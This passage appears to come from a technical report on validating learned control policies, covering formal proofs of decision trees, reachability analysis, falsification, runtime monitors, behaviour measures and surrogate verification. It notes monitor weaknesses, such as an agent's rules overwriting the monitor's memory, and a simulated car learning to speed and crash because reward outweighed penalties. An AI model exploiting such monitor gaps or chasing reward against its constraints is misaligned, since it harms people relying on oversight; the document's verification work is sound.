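*x* < *x*ₚ ⇒ *x*ₚ′ = *x*ₚ − 1 and *x*′ = *x* + *v*

where ′ marks the value at the next step. Further constraints describe the other leaves and the way the ball bounces. The proof then goes as follows:

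1. Write out the constraints for 40 steps in a row, which is long enough for the slowest ball to cross the screen and return.
2. Require the ball to start in the upper half of the screen.
3. Add the opposite of the desired result, namely that the ball never gets back to the upper half.
4. Give everything to a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying all the constraints at once.

Any solution describes a game that the tree loses. If there is no solution, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies, so the tree never loses.

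The solver found a losing game near the edge of the screen, which led the researchers to repair the tree. It then proved in under five seconds that no losing game remained. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked, but that changes the game instead of the player, and a validator can rarely change the environment outside a simulation.

The proof for balancing a pole on a cart was more limited. It covered every starting state in a small region, but only for the first ten steps, while test runs lasted 200. It also replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

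The pole experiment also shows why the choice of property matters. A tree and the network it copied both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, meaning neither reliably brought the pole back to rest upright. The score measured only whether the pole fell too far. Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree, using a different expert, before they could prove stability for states close to upright.

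### How far can verification go with neural policies?

Neural networks are much harder to verify than trees. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they proved a weaker guarantee about how far the inputs could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. So a program can easily verify a tree that is far too long for a person to read.

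Many newer methods use reachability analysis, which calculates the range of states that a system could reach. The difficulty is keeping this range from growing too wide. Suppose an aircraft's height error *h* is between −1 and 1, and the policy corrects it by *a* = −0.5*h*. The new error is *h* + *a* = 0.5*h*, so the error halves at each step. But a verifier that tracks only the separate ranges of *h* (−1 to 1) and *a* (−0.5 to 0.5) has to allow for a new error anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about ±58, so it cannot prove that the aircraft is safe, even though the true error is at most 0.001.

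Tools such as POLAR and Verisig 2.0 track how the action depends on the state, which gives tighter ranges. These tools now have their own category in a yearly competition. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses verification to help repair controllers as well as check them. But these methods still need a mathematical model of the environment. For a household robot that works from camera images, that model would have to include what every possible kitchen looks like.

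Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that deep networks have made traditional formal analysis of robot policies difficult. A weaker alternative is falsification, which searches for a run that breaks a rule. Signal temporal logic helps because it can score how well a run obeys a rule. If the rule is to stay at least two metres from people, the score is the closest distance minus two. A run whose closest distance is 2.3 metres scores 0.3, and a negative score means a violation. A search program can keep changing the starting conditions to lower the score. This can find faults much faster than random runs, but a fault may still exist if the search finds nothing.

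### Perception and specifications

Language models have made some proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

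EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 places where a test passes data to a library. The proofs show that the test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not rule out other kinds of bug.

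A similar proof might be possible for the robot programs that coding agents write. It could show that the pin-insertion program never crashes on any image up to a certain size. Proving that the program always finds the hole would require a formula for which images contain a hole and where, and nobody has one. A developer could instead assume that the measured position is within a millimetre of the true one, and prove that the pin then goes in. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) deals with controllers that do not know their exact state. But someone still has to establish how large the uncertainty can be, and a dark room or a dirty lens could push the error past that limit.

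A proof also depends on its specification, because a program can satisfy a wrong specification and still do the wrong thing. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used coding agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark in which a program must write code and prove it correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the audit supports their argument. They also point out that writing code in formal terms finds real bugs even without a complete proof. In one case, a few short prompts to Claude led to 16 sets of fixes for a software toolkit.

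Suppose a pilot agent is given the rule that it must not land without clearance from the tower, with no exception for a failed radio. A proof that the agent always follows this rule would guarantee that it never lands once its radio has failed.

### Checking an agent during operation

A monitor only has to check the situation the agent is in, so it can respond to conditions that nobody tested. In the S-Assess library, Wallace uses a goal tree of correct behaviour to check an agent's options before the agent chooses one. A second tree records what the agent has done so far. S-Assess temporarily adds each option to this second tree, compares the result with the goal tree, and rejects the option if it does not belong to the current goal or comes in the wrong order.

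Wallace tested the library on a simulated agent that had to get, prepare and eat food. The agent would propose its six actions in any order, and might preheat the oven repeatedly. Wallace ran it 50 times with each of six constraint trees, and the agent's behaviour always matched the tree. This shows that the library enforces its constraints on a simple task, but not whether anyone can write or learn the right constraints for a hard one.

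If the library rejects every option, the agent can do nothing, fall back on more general knowledge, or ask a person. Doing nothing is fine in a kitchen but not when an aircraft is about to land. The agent's own rules could also overwrite the library's data, because both use the same memory. Wallace planned to make the library's part of that memory read-only.

A monitor can also use written rules. For "never enter the zone until cleared", it only needs to store whether clearance has come, and it reports a violation if the agent enters first. The rule also requires that clearance eventually come, but the monitor cannot report a violation of this requirement because clearance might still come later. With a deadline, such as "clearance must come within 30 minutes", the monitor can detect a violation.

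False alarms add up over a long run. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects one correct decision in 1,000. If a flight involves 1,000 decisions and the errors are independent, about 63% of flights will have at least one false alarm. The monitor also depends on accurate perception. If it uses the same camera software as the policy, and that software fails to detect a cyclist, both will miss it.

### Scoring a pattern of actions

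Some faults are visible only across many decisions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests. Each choice may be reasonable, but playing the song that often is clearly a bug.

They define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

*m*: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, their example is

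*m*(π) = average over *o* in *D* of [1 − π(slow down | *o*)]

where *D* is a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another. If the policy's chances of slowing down in three such observations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is the average of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which is 0.4.

A program can check the policy using only its action probabilities for the chosen observations, so nobody has to read the policy or run it on the road. This is useful for rare conditions. A validator could create 100 observations with a failed radio and calculate how likely a pilot agent is to land in each case. After an update, the validator can use the same observations to check whether a habit has become stronger.

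A test of this approach used a simulated four-lane motorway with 50 other vehicles. It averaged the policy's probabilities of turning left, turning right or speeding up in six situations where those actions had led to a crash two steps later. The car first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right. Later in training it drove faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. Someone looking only at the total reward could have missed this change.

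Choosing the observations and the formula is hard. The tailgating score, for example, also counts a car that moves safely into another lane, because that car does not slow down. A measure of overtaking that uses observations from 20 metres behind would give a low score to a car that always pulls out at 10 metres. A policy may also act strangely in situations it would never reach, which would distort its score. Rachum and colleagues propose ways to explain why a score is high, but they have not yet built any of them.

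A score also does not show what an action would lead to. A high probability of speeding up behind another car suggests danger, but only a simulation, a proof or a real drive can show whether the car would hit anything.

### Evidence for a learned driver

In end-to-end driving, a neural network controls the car directly from sensor data. Justifying its use on the road by testing alone is slow. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, the network would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is no higher than theirs. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years to cover that distance. Retraining the network to fix one fault could change how it drives in any situation, so strictly speaking the count would start again.

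A developer could count a more common event instead, such as hard braking. If the acceptable rate were one unnecessary hard stop per 10,000 miles, 30,000 miles without one would be enough. But the developer would need separate evidence that fewer hard stops mean fewer deaths.

The choice of event also matters. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2025 document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, about robotaxis that braked unnecessarily hard near cyclists, which made other vehicles more likely to rear-end the robotaxis. A count of collisions with cyclists would not have revealed this risk. A behaviour measure could compare how hard the network brakes with and without a cyclist in the scene, and a monitor could record sudden stops on the road.

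A regulator may have no access to the network's internals. *ROVER* (2025) proposes a way for regulators to check such black-box robot policies against rules about what must happen over time, but the regulator still has to choose the right rules.

### When the evidence is about a copy

Many of these methods are easier to apply to a tree or short program than to a neural network, so a validator might test or verify a surrogate instead. Evidence about a surrogate applies to the deployed policy only to the extent that the two are shown to agree. For example, the proof that the repaired Pong tree never loses does not cover the network that the tree copied, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether that network has faults of its own.

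Even when a tree agrees closely with a network, a proof about the tree may not cover much of the network's behavior. Suppose the two match on 99% of decisions and the disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree on every decision in a run of 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof about the tree would not cover the other 63% of runs, though many of them might still be safe.

Measuring agreement on whole runs doesn't give a tighter limit on the network's failure rate either. If the network and a verified tree agree at every step of 300 runs, the validator can be 95% confident that they disagree in at most about 1% of runs, and therefore that the network fails in at most about 1%. But the network has then completed 300 runs without a failure, which supports the same limit without the tree. The proof about the tree helps limit the network's failure rate only if the validator can also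 prove that the two agree. Otherwise, it is safer to put the tree in control.

Rollouts and behaviour measures therefore work for neural policies that nobody can read, while proofs are easiest for trees and short programs. A rule such as "call the tower before landing" is not executable, but it can supply the property that a proof or monitor checks.

| Evidence | What it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
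| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | Independent runs and accurate scoring | A limit on the failure rate in the tested mix of conditions | Other conditions and very rare failures |
| Falsification | A simulator and a rule that can score runs | A particular run that breaks the rule | Faults that the search does not reach |
| Formal proof | A mathematical model of the environment, an exact property and a policy that a solver can handle | That every run the model allows has the property | Errors in perception, the model or the property |
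| Monitoring | A rule or behaviour model, reliable observations and a safe fallback | That the agent is breaking a rule, sometimes early enough to stop it | Faults that no rule covers |
| Behaviour measure | The policy's outputs for a chosen set of observations | How strongly the policy tends to act in a certain way | The consequences of the actions, and situations outside the set |
| Tests or proofs of a surrogate | Evidence that the surrogate and the deployed policy agree | The same as for the surrogate, where the two agree | Faults that appear where they disagree |
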